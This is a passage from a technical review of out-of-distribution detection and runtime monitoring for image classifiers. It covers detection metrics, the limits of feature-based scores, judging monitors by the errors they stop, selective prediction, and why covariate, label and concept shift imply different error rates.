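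The common measure of how well an OOD score works is FPR@95, the false positive rate at 95% detection. Its meaning depends on which inputs count as positives. If OOD inputs are the positives, the threshold is set to catch 95% of them, and FPR@95 is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged. Many papers, including those of Li and colleagues and of Müller and Hein, treat in-distribution inputs as the positives. Their threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, and their FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that it also accepts. This second quantity is a miss rate, and is called that in the results below.

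Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, published a comparison in October 2026. They ran it on 11 ImageNet models and on six network architectures that they trained on CIFAR-100. It includes ViM, which combines features with logits, and their own score, VarRatio. Let $d_c(x)$ be the Mahalanobis distance from an input to the mean of class $c$, with features scaled to length 1. Then

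$$s_{\text{VarRatio}}(x) = \log \min_c d_c(x) - \log \operatorname{Var}_c\, d_c(x).$$

A familiar input should be close to one class mean and far from the others, so its distances to the class means should vary widely. An input that is about equally far from every class mean gets a higher score.

| Score | ImageNet, near OOD: AUROC | ImageNet, far OOD: AUROC | ImageNet: miss rate | CIFAR-100: AUROC | CIFAR-100: miss rate |
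|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.77 | 0.85 | 61% | 0.76 | 82% |
| Energy | 0.72 | 0.79 | 63% | 0.77 | 81% |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.76 | 0.90 | 57% | 0.79 | 76% |
| ViM | 0.77 | 0.91 | 52% | 0.79 | 75% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 0.80 | 0.92 | 46% | 0.79 | 73% |
| VarRatio | 0.82 | 0.94 | 42% | 0.81 | 73% |

The miss rates are averages over all the OOD datasets, with a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. Even the best detector missed about two in five OOD images on ImageNet and nearly three in four on CIFAR-100. The figures for nearest neighbour and ViM are somewhat too favourable, because Lee and Kang tuned both scores on the test data to give them an advantage over VarRatio.

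The averages also hide large differences between models. Energy's AUROC on ImageNet ranged from 0.525 with one model to 0.904 with another. A more accurate classifier doesn't guarantee better detection. Müller and Hein compared two image models, with 87.1% and 84.5% accuracy. With the ordinary Mahalanobis score, the more accurate model missed 58.2% of the images in NINCO, a hand-checked OOD collection, while the other missed 31.3%.

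### Why most flagged inputs may be ordinary

AUROC and the miss rate don't depend on how common OOD inputs are, but the fraction of flagged inputs that are OOD does. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 1% are OOD, and its detector catches 95% of those with a false positive rate of 5%. It flags 95 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so only 95 of the 590 flagged inputs, or about 16%, are OOD.

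In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs are OOD, the detector catches a share $d$ of them and its false positive rate is $f$, Bayes' theorem gives

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

With 10% of inputs OOD, about 68% of the same detector's flags would be right. Lowering the false positive rate to 0.5% without any loss of detection would make about 66% of flags right even with only 1% of inputs OOD. In practice, however, a stricter threshold also catches fewer OOD inputs.

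The detector in this example is much better than those in the table. At a 5% false positive rate, Mahalanobis++ caught 54% of OOD images on ImageNet. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 inputs were OOD, it would flag 54 of them and the same 495 ordinary inputs, so only about 10% of the flagged inputs would be OOD. An operator who sends every flagged case to a person should expect a queue of mostly ordinary cases. These figures don't measure whether the model's predictions on those cases are wrong.

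### The argument that the scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that detectors built on a classifier have a deeper problem than imperfect formulas, which is that they don't measure whether an input came from a different distribution. A score based on features measures whether the input's features are unusual, and one based on logits measures whether the model is uncertain which label to give.

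MSP, energy, Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores are all computed from the classifier's features, the first two through the logits. If an unseen class has the same features as a known class, none of these scores can be used to distinguish them.

Training gives the network little reason to prevent this, because it rewards features that separate the known classes from each other. Li and colleagues trained a network on the cats, trucks and airplanes in CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. Features such as wheels, wings and fur would be enough to separate those three classes, but fur wouldn't distinguish a cat from a dog. When the network was given pictures of dogs, the features it computed for them almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

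A network trained on only three classes is an extreme case, so they also looked for missing information in four networks trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For each network and OOD dataset, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of both in-distribution and OOD images, then tested it on images it hadn't seen. Because the oracle learns from OOD examples that a real detector wouldn't have, its performance estimates how much useful information the features contain. On the harder OOD datasets, even the oracle couldn't separate the two groups cleanly.

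Li and colleagues call the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 an irreducible error that no score based on those features can avoid. That is somewhat too strong, because their oracle uses only a straight boundary between the groups, and a curved one might separate the same features better. The experiment is still good evidence that some of the information is missing from the features or hard to extract.

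Even when the features contain the information needed to distinguish an OOD dataset, usually only a few directions in feature space carry it, and the rest add noise to the Mahalanobis distance. To measure how much this noise hurts detection, Li and colleagues applied principal components analysis to the in-distribution and OOD features together. They kept 32, 64, 128 or 256 components, whichever gave the Mahalanobis score its highest AUROC. Detection improved by more than 10 percentage points on average.

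An operator can't choose components this way without already having the OOD data. Components chosen for one OOD dataset also didn't help on others. For one vision transformer, the 32 components that helped detect ImageNet-OOD (photographs from classes outside ImageNet's 1,000) made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants and animals.

Balachandran gives a mathematical reason. Suppose that the OOD features have the same covariance as the source features, but their mean differs by a vector $\Delta$. The AUROC of a Mahalanobis detector then depends only on

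$$\sqrt{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} \Delta},$$

the size of the difference relative to normal variation. A classifier that had seen both groups could use the direction of $\Delta$ to separate them, but a detector that knows only the source data has no way to learn that direction.

Uncertainty about a label differs from uncertainty about where an input came from. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a model may reasonably be unsure of the label even though the photographs are in-distribution. Li and colleagues found that scores based on logits distinguished such photographs from ImageNet-OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The striped textures show the opposite error, since the model was confident about images from outside its classes. Across 14 networks and three OOD datasets, MSP had an average miss rate of 66.5%.

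These premises support the claim that a classifier can fail to distinguish some unseen classes from the ones it was trained on, and that a new formula for its features or logits won't necessarily fix this. They don't show how often such classes appear in deployment. A score that doesn't directly measure unfamiliarity can still be useful if unfamiliar inputs usually have unusual features, and the far-OOD results on ImageNet suggest that they often do.

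Balachandran's experiments suggest that the size of the gap varies a great deal. They compared detectors with a linear classifier that had seen OOD labels, in 19 settings covering images, documents and text. The gap in AUROC was only 0.001 for a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, between 0.02 and 0.10 for most near-OOD classes, and 0.29 in the hardest case. The comparison isn't exact, because the linear classifier worked from a summary of how the network responds to small disturbances. In one setting, an ordinary Mahalanobis score beat the classifier.

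Balachandran also found that a mistake in building a benchmark can look like a failure of the detector. In a test on scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326 for memos, well below chance. Memos were in both the model's training data and the detector's reference sample, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After Balachandran removed memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

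### Outlier exposure, larger models and hybrid scores

One response to the argument is to give the model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{in}}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{out}}\big[\ell(f(x'), u)\big].$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy loss, $x'$ is an outlier, and $u$ gives every class the same probability. The second term trains the model to make uncertain predictions on outliers, and $\alpha$ controls the weight of that term. Developers rarely have examples of the OOD inputs that will arrive, so they use a large and varied collection of outliers as a substitute, as *AP-OOD* (2026) explains.

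The outliers used in training have to resemble the unfamiliar inputs the model will receive. In Li and colleagues' experiments, outlier exposure improved the detection of most unseen classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs they used as outliers. It also reduced accuracy by more than 10% on altered images of known classes. *AOE* (2026) reports similarly uneven results for models trained on CIFAR-100, where outlier exposure achieved an AUROC of 0.999 on Tiny ImageNet but only 0.767 on CIFAR-10. The usual outliers in this kind of experiment come from the same source as Tiny ImageNet, which probably explains much of the difference.

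Adding a "something else" class has the same weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network recognised bottles and cans as something else, but did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

Lee and Kang measured how much of the benefit of training on OOD examples carries over to new data. They left the classifier unchanged and trained a linear detector on its features. In one version, they trained the detector on half of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half. In the other, they trained it on different OOD datasets from the one they tested it on, as they would have to in deployment.

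| Detector | ImageNet: AUROC | CIFAR-100: AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same OOD dataset | 0.989 | 0.945 |
| Trained on other OOD datasets | 0.917 | 0.747 |
| VarRatio, with no OOD training | 0.891 | 0.808 |

On CIFAR-100, detectors that learned from other OOD datasets did worse than detectors that used no OOD data. The gap was larger at the threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images. On ImageNet, the detector missed 5% of images from the familiar OOD dataset and 35% from a new one. Performance did not drop this way when Lee and Kang used OOD examples only to choose a single constant in a score. An operator who buys a trained detector should therefore ask whether the vendor tested it on a kind of OOD data not used in its training.

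Larger models help because they learn more varied features. On ImageNet-OOD, the miss rate of MSP fell from 83% with a small network to 56% with a very large one trained on internet-scale data. But Li and colleagues found that even in the large model, the oracle's AUROC was more than 5 points below perfect. Some of the gains from large training sets may also come from training on classes that were meant to be unseen. Detection on ImageNet-OOD jumped for models first trained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-OOD takes its images.

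Higher accuracy alone doesn't reliably improve detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models that shared an architecture but were trained in different ways. As accuracy on the source data increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell.

Hybrid scores combine features with logits in the hope that one will detect inputs the other misses. Li and colleagues tested the simplest version, which adds a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score. It helped some models detect textures but had no clear advantage on the other two OOD datasets. ViM, another hybrid score, didn't consistently beat the separate scores either. The logits are computed from the features, so combining the two can make better use of the information in the features but can't add information they lack.

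Another approach is to train several models and measure how much they disagree, on the theory that they should agree only about familiar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this kind of uncertainty shrinks as the source data grow, because the models have less room to differ. Unseen classes can still exist, however much source data the developers collected.

### What a detector can learn from source data alone

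Learnability theory is the study of when any detection method could succeed, whatever features it uses. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) considers a learner that sees only source inputs. The learner knows which pairs of source and OOD distributions are possible, but not which pair it faces. OOD detection is learnable if the learner can get within any chosen margin of the lowest possible error rate, at any chosen level of confidence.

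This requirement has two versions. Uniform learnability means that a fixed number of source inputs is enough for every possible pair of distributions. Non-uniform learnability means that the learner eventually succeeds, but the number of inputs it needs can depend on the pair and may have no upper limit across pairs.

| Assumption about source and OOD inputs | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
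|---|---|---|
| Their regions don't overlap | No | No |
| Their regions are more than a known distance apart | Yes | Yes, if the source region has a limited size |
| Their regions don't overlap, and the density of one group changes smoothly | Yes | Yes, if the source region has a limited size |
| Their regions don't overlap, and the source region is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
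| As above, and the source distribution has a density | Yes | No, even if the source region has a limited size |

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The result in the first row holds even though a perfect detector exists whenever the regions don't overlap. A finite sample of source inputs fits infinitely many pairs of distributions, so a new point that isn't in the sample could belong to the source region under one pair and to the OOD region under another. More source data never settle the question for every pair.

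A known minimum distance $\tau$ between the regions solves this problem. Garov and Chaudhuri propose a learner that accepts only inputs that couldn't be OOD under any pair consistent with the sample. Given the minimum distance, the learner accepts every input within $\tau$ of a source input and flags the rest, so it is a nearest-neighbour detector with $k = 1$ and threshold $\tau$. It flags many ordinary inputs at first, but fewer as source data fill the region.

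These positive results are more hopeful than earlier theory and may help explain why nearest-neighbour and other distance scores work on many benchmarks. They are less reassuring about a particular deployment, because an operator can't check the minimum distance against OOD inputs that haven't arrived. That minimum must also hold in the space where the detector measures distance. Dogs and cats are easy to tell apart in photographs, but their features overlap in the network trained on cats, trucks and airplanes. Adding more photographs of those three classes to the reference sample wouldn't help a detector that uses those features find the dogs.

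## An unfamiliar input is not always a wrong prediction

Even a perfect OOD detector wouldn't separate a model's right predictions from its wrong ones, because a model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) gives examples from a network that sorts the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes.

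| | Right prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a truck, labelled "truck" | An ordinary photograph of a frog that the network misclassifies |
| Unfamiliar input | A heavily overexposed photograph of a cat, still labelled "cat" | A photograph of a dinosaur, which isn't one of the ten classes |

An OOD detector is designed to separate the rows of this table, but the operator cares about the columns. The system loses a correct prediction if the detector flags the overexposed cat, and it lets an error through if the detector accepts the frog.

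The network was right about 93.7% of the ordinary photographs. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% when Guérin and colleagues doubled the brightness, and to 37.9% when they quadrupled it. Suppose the network receives 1,000 ordinary photographs and 1,000 at double brightness, and a detector flags exactly the bright ones. The detector stops 196 errors, but it also discards 804 correct predictions and misses 63 errors on ordinary photographs. At four times the brightness, it would stop 621 errors and discard 379 correct predictions.

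The example also shows that "out of distribution" can be vague, because there is no obvious brightness at which a photograph stops being familiar. Guérin and colleagues mention that one could remove the ambiguity by calling a set of images OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold. This definition is close to that of a harmful shift, and both apply to sets of inputs, not single ones.

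### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers should judge a monitor by the wrong predictions it discards. In their view, OOD detection is a stand-in for this task, and it assumes that a network handles whatever resembles its training data and nothing else. They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$\mathcal{D}_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

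where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct label. Any other input is out of model scope (OMS). Two networks trained on the same data have the same source distribution but different scopes, because they make different mistakes.

A monitor can't compute the scope in deployment because that requires the correct labels. But researchers can use the scope to evaluate a monitor, by running the model on labelled test data and checking which errors the monitor flags. This works for monitors based on any of the OOD scores in the previous section.

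To see how much the two standards differ, Guérin and colleagues paired each of three source image sets with nine OOD sets. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. They tested each pairing with two network architectures, for a total of 54 scenarios.

They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the true OOD labels, then measured its recall (the share of the network's errors that it flagged) and its precision (the share of flagged inputs on which the network was wrong). Even with new classes, where one would expect it to do best, its median recall was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in most scenarios. Recall was lower still for altered images and attacks. Precision was always 1 for new classes but considerably lower for the other two groups, because the network classified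 many of those images correctly.

The 7% figure would be much higher in a deployment where unfamiliar inputs are rare. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images belong to new classes, and the network misclassifies 6.3% of the other 9,900. It makes about 724 errors, and a perfect OOD detector stops only the 100 on new classes, or 14% of the errors.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors in pairs, and the results depended on whether the monitors were judged on detecting OOD inputs or errors. A monitor called Outside-the-Box, which flags an input when its features fall outside boxes drawn around the training features, clearly had the highest recall for errors but not for OOD inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for stopping errors. Most of the monitors had an advantage they wouldn't have in deployment, because Guérin and colleagues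 used the best threshold for each and did not study how to choose one.

Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, including examples the model gets wrong, so the monitor also accepts similar inputs. Leaving those examples out raised the average recall of a simple version of the Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, with almost no loss of precision.

### Selective prediction and the risk–coverage curve

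One way to use a monitor for this goal is selective prediction, in which the system acts on a prediction only if a confidence score $g(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise uses a fallback. A negated OOD score can serve as the confidence score.

Two quantities describe the result. Coverage is the share of inputs whose predictions the system accepts, $P(g(X) \geq \tau)$. Selective risk is the model's average loss on those inputs, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines in a form equivalent to

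$$R_{\text{sel}}(\tau) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\,\mathbf{1}\{g(X) \geq \tau\}\big]}{P(g(X) \geq \tau)}.$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for accepted inputs and 0 for the rest. If the loss counts mistakes, selective risk is the error rate among accepted predictions.

Suppose a classifier makes 120 errors on 1,000 photographs of cats, trucks and airplanes. The operator sorts the predictions by confidence and rejects them 200 at a time, starting with the least confident.

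| Coverage | Predictions accepted | Errors among them | Selective risk | Accepted errors as a share of all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 120 | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| 80% | 800 | 50 | 6.3% | 5.0% |
| 60% | 600 | 20 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 40% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 20% | 200 | 2 | 1.0% | 0.2% |

The risk–coverage curve plots the fourth column against the first. An operator who can tolerate a 4% error rate on accepted predictions could choose 60% coverage and send the other 400 photographs to a person. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the selective risk would stay near 12% however many predictions the operator rejected. If the model were most confident about its mistakes, rejecting its least confident predictions would raise the selective risk.

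Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, the AURC, which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. Lower is better. The selective risk in the five rows above averages 4.9%, compared with 12% for a useless score. The AURC falls when the classifier is more accurate or the score ranks errors better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that the AURC gives too much weight to confident errors. For example, if the most confident prediction is wrong, the selective risk at the lowest coverage is 100%. They prefer to average what they call generalized risk (the last column), which is the probability that a prediction is both wrong and accepted. In their comparison of 13 confidence scores, this change substantially altered the ranking on five of six datasets.

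### Confidence scores under several kinds of shift

In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) make a similar case to Guérin and colleagues. They point out that many OOD papers state the goal of catching a classifier's failures but test only whether a method can identify outliers, using almost only new classes. Research on detecting misclassified inputs does test for failures, but mostly on data with no shift.

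Jaeger and colleagues therefore tested scores from both fields on the same failures. They used six source datasets, including wildlife photographs and microscope images of tissue, and several kinds of shift. Some images had noise, blur or other corruptions. Others showed new subclasses of a known class, such as an unfamiliar breed of ape, for which "ape" is still the right answer. Still others belonged to entirely new classes.

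They found that no method from the literature beat softmax confidence across the whole range. Either the ordinary maximum softmax probability (MSP) or a version averaged over 50 randomly perturbed runs of the network was best or close to best on everything except new classes. Their results for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 show the pattern:

| Test images | AURC with MSP | AURC with Mahalanobis distance |
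|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Corrupted images | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New subclasses of known classes | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The test sets differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. For the last three rows, Jaeger and colleagues left out errors on known classes to measure how well each score handled the new ones. Mahalanobis distance did much worse than MSP on new subclasses, which are unfamiliar but still have a right answer, and better than MSP on two of the three sets of new classes. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that OOD methods lead mainly when the new classes are very different from the old ones, though in this table Mahalanobis distance also beat MSP on CIFAR-10, whose classes are similar. Small differences deserve little weight, since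 three of the four researchers later joined Traub in criticising the AURC.

One comparison shows why it is useful for a measure to include the classifier's accuracy. ConfidNet, a method that trains an extra network to estimate confidence, ranked errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 better than the averaged softmax score did. But averaging also made the classifier more accurate, which left fewer errors to catch, and averaging had the lower (better) AURC on both datasets.

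They also found a numerical fault that can make MSP look worse than it is. When a network is very confident, ordinary 32-bit arithmetic may round many of its top probabilities to exactly 1, which destroys their order. For the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, switching to 64-bit numbers raised the probability that a right prediction scored above a wrong one from 0.86 to 0.95, without changing the classifier's accuracy.

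More recent work supports the main finding for known classes. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested networks that recognise human actions from video and estimated motion. On the Kinetics-600 dataset, MSP separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.80 for the energy score. MSP also did better on two other datasets, and the two scores performed almost equally on a fourth. Liu and colleagues add that outlier exposure can make errors harder to detect because it narrows the range of the model's confidence on ordinary inputs.

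### Reasons to flag unfamiliar inputs anyway

Despite these results, OOD detection is still useful for inputs from unseen classes. Every label the model can give such an input is wrong, so a correct flag always stops an error. This is why Guérin and colleagues' perfect detector had a precision of 1 on new classes.

Confidence scores can also fail on inputs far from the source data because, as Li and colleagues argue, being uncertain about a label is different from being OOD. If a network that sorts cars from trucks gave dogs confidence scores as high as those it gave trucks, no confidence threshold could reject the dogs without also rejecting many trucks.

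Judging monitors by how well they detect errors also has a limit, because it tests them only on the shifts in the test data. Guérin and colleagues say that researchers can easily measure error detection because they have labelled test data, but a deployed model may meet a shift that nobody thought to include. A monitor that ranked errors well on blurred and brightened photographs may rank them poorly on photographs taken in fog.

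An unfamiliar input can matter to a safety engineer even if the prediction is right. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) reviews the use of OOD detection in safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. A safety case covers an operational design domain, the conditions in which the developers intend the system to work. For a self-driving car, these might include the country, the type of road and the heaviest rain it should handle.

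Hodge and colleagues use a traffic-sign detector built for Europe to show how inputs inside and outside a model's intended domain can cause errors. A Chinese sign is outside the domain. A rare European sign is inside it, but the training data may contain too few examples for the model to learn it. A third sign may have plenty of examples, but the model may still have failed to learn it. A check of the car's location would catch only the first problem, and an OOD detector might catch the second. The third sign resembles the training data, so catching that error requires a monitor that checks for evidence that a prediction is wrong.

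Hodge and colleagues warn against treating "in distribution" as safe and "out of distribution" as unsafe, as they say some papers do. A car may handle an unfamiliar road well, but the safety case rests on an assumed domain and gives no guarantee outside it. Even if the detector reads the Chinese sign correctly, the developers have no evidence that it will read the next one correctly.

The disagreement is therefore partly about what the operator needs. An operator who wants as many correct predictions as possible should judge a monitor by the errors it stops and the correct predictions it discards. If the operator must also show that the system runs only under conditions its developers have tested, there is a further reason to reject unfamiliar inputs, even ones the model might get right. In either case, how many correct predictions to give up depends on the harm errors cause and the drawbacks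 of the fallback.

### Running several monitors together

An operator can use one score to detect unfamiliar inputs and another to detect likely errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose accepting a prediction only if both scores pass their thresholds. They count every accepted OOD input as an error, so the selective risk becomes

$$\frac{\text{accepted errors on familiar inputs} + \text{accepted OOD inputs}}{\text{all accepted inputs}}.$$

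In the worked example, a confidence threshold accepted 800 photographs, including 50 errors. If 100 photographs of dogs also arrive and 60 of them pass the threshold, the selective risk rises from 6.3% to 12.8%. If an OOD detector then removes 50 of those 60 dog photographs, along with 40 photographs that the model had classified correctly, the selective risk falls to 7.8%.

On a given test set, the best pair of thresholds can't do worse than the best single one, because the operator can set the second threshold to accept everything, but this guarantee doesn't extend to new data. Li, Sha and colleagues found that adding an OOD score to MSP helped considerably when the new classes were very different from the old ones, but only slightly when they were similar. This broadly agrees with what Jaeger and colleagues found.

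Joint evaluation can also change which model looks best. Li, Sha and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-100 in the usual way and another with CutMix, which pastes pieces of training images together. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as OOD, but its confidence scores were worse at separating correct predictions from errors. When they measured OOD detection and error detection together, the ordinary network scored higher.

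Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, combined three monitors for a network that locates the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They ran the monitors in this order:

1. A domain monitor checks whether the aircraft's position and orientation lie within the intended approach path. It uses flight data of the kind that satellite positioning and motion sensors would supply.
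2. An OOD monitor checks the image's brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are). It rejects values at the extremes of the training data.
3. An OMS monitor runs after the network and checks whether the numbers just before its output resemble those from correct detections in training.

Dario and colleagues use "OOD monitor" only for methods that don't use the model's internals. Under their definition, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis scores are OMS monitors.

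They tested the system on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that the network hadn't seen in training. An image counted as an error if the network missed the runway, located it too inaccurately or reported one that wasn't there. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all images, and the last is the selective risk calculated from them.

| Monitors in use | Errors stopped | Errors let through | Right predictions discarded | Error rate among accepted images |
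|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain only | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD only | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS only | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors stopped nearly half the errors. Their gains add up, which Dario and colleagues take as a sign that the monitors complement each other. But the combined system rejected 41% of images, and rejecting that many at random would have stopped about 41% of the errors. The OOD monitor rejected 19% of images and stopped 20% of the errors, which is hardly better than chance. Only the OMS monitor was clearly selective, rejecting 11% of images and stopping 20% of the errors.

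The OOD monitor was more useful when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The OOD monitor stopped all of these errors, while the OMS monitor stopped only about 6%. They explain that the OMS monitor relies on the network's internal signals, which the noise also disrupts, so they recommend removing clearly unfamiliar images first and using the OMS monitor on the rest.

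But the OOD monitor rejected almost every image with the lightest noise too, and the network classified about 68% of those images correctly. The monitor also missed many real errors. With medium frosted blur, which imitates looking through frosted glass, the network was wrong on 39% of images, but the monitor rejected only about 16% of those wrong predictions. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor discard too many correct predictions for use in safety-critical systems.

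## Why the same alarm can mean different risks

After a population alarm, the operator knows that the inputs have changed but not what the model's new error rate is. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved that the operator can't determine this rate from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs alone, because the same data are compatible with several target error rates. Collecting more unlabelled inputs doesn't help.

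### The impossibility argument

The argument assumes that the operator fully knows the source distribution (inputs and labels together) and the distribution of target inputs. No real operator knows this much, but the assumption means that sampling error doesn't affect the argument.

The model's error rate on the target distribution is the error rate at each input, averaged over the inputs that arrive:

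$$R_T(f) = \sum_x p_T(x)\, P_T(Y \neq f(x) \mid X = x).$$

The operator knows how common each input is in deployment, $p_T(x)$, and what the model predicts for it, $f(x)$, but not the probability of each label given the input, $P_T(Y \mid X)$. The source data provide only $P_S(Y \mid X)$, which can differ from $P_T(Y \mid X)$ whatever the target inputs are.

Suppose two different versions of $P_T(Y \mid X)$ are both possible. They then imply different shares of positive labels for some group of inputs. Take two classifiers that agree everywhere except on that group, where one always predicts "positive" and the other "negative". The difference between their error rates depends on the share of positives in the group, so it differs between the two versions. At least one of the classifiers must therefore have two possible error rates, and the operator can't tell which is correct.

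A method can estimate the target accuracy of every classifier only if assumptions about the shift leave exactly one possible $P_T(Y \mid X)$. Garg and colleagues point out that this makes the task as hard as finding the best classifier for the target distribution, because anyone who knew $P_T(Y \mid X)$ could build that classifier by predicting the most likely label for each input.

An operator can estimate risk from unlabeled inputs by assuming covariate shift, which means that $P_T(Y \mid X)$ is the same as in the source distribution. This requires that every target input could also occur in the source distribution. Assuming label shift also works, because the operator can usually infer the new label frequencies from the inputs. But the two assumptions can give different risk estimates for the same inputs, so no single method is right under both.

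The theorem concerns methods meant to work for every classifier. For one particular model, a weaker assumption can be enough. For example, the operator could assume that the model's positive and negative predictions are each right as often as before, even if the labels of some inputs have changed. The operator can't confirm that assumption from the unlabelled inputs either.

### One change in the inputs, several error rates

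A small example shows how much the risk behind the same alarm can differ. Suppose half of all cases are positive, and a binary feature equals 1 for 90% of positives and 30% of negatives. The model predicts "positive" whenever the feature is 1. It misses 10% of the positives and wrongly flags 30% of the negatives, so its error rate is 20%. The feature is 1 in 60% of cases, and 75% of those cases are positive, compared with 12.5% of the cases where the feature is 0.

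In deployment, the share of ones rises to 80%. With a thousand inputs on each side, any reasonable two-sample test would raise an alarm.

If this is covariate shift, the model is still wrong about 25% of ones and 12.5% of zeros. Its error rate is now

$$0.8 \times 25\% + 0.2 \times 12.5\% = 22.5\%.$$

If it is label shift, the feature is still 1 for 90% of positives and 30% of negatives, so the share of positives $\pi$ must satisfy $0.9\pi + 0.3(1 - \pi) = 0.8$. That gives $\pi = 5/6$, and the error rate is

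$$\tfrac{5}{6} \times 10\% + \tfrac{1}{6} \times 30\% \approx 13.3\%.$$

Under concept shift, the error rate can take almost any value. The model makes no mistakes if all the ones are now positive and all the zeros negative, and it is always wrong if the reverse is true.

| | Share of ones | Positives among ones | Positives among zeros | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 60% | 75% | 12.5% | 20% |
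| Covariate shift | 80% | 75% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| Label shift | 80% | 94% | 42% | 13.3% |
| Concept shift | 80% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |

With a tolerance of 2 points, the covariate shift is harmful and the label shift is benign, although both raise the same alarm. Garg and colleagues give a similar example in which each class's inputs follow a bell curve and the mix of the two curves changes. They show that every classifier has a different error rate under covariate shift than under label shift.

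A wrong assumption can also lead to a harmful correction. An operator who assumed label shift would raise the predicted probability for ones from 75% to 94%. If the change were a covariate shift, the original 75% would be correct and 94% would be overconfident. *Agentic systems in computational pathology*, a review of AI in the study of tissue samples, cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues showing that confusing the two shifts can make a model's probabilities less accurate.

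The inputs can sometimes rule out an assumption. Under label shift, the share of ones can't exceed 90%, its level when every case is positive, so if it rose to 95%, the operator would know that something else had changed. But no distribution of inputs can rule out concept shift.

### Harmless shifts and invisible ones

A large shift can leave the error rate unchanged. Under label shift, the error rate is a weighted average of the model's error rates on each class, so it stays the same if those rates are equal. Podkopaev and Ramdas illustrate this with two classes whose inputs form round clouds, centred 4 standard deviations apart. The share of the positive class falls from 70% to 30%. A model that draws its boundary halfway between the clouds misclassifies about 2.3% of each class, so its overall error rate is about 2.3% both before and after the shift. The KS gap on the coordinate that separates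 the clouds is 0.38, twice the threshold for an alarm with 100 inputs on each side.

Such a shift is harmless only for the loss the operator has chosen. In the same example, the share of positive predictions that are wrong rises from 1% to 5% because positive cases have become rarer. An operator who has to act on every positive prediction might well consider that harmful.

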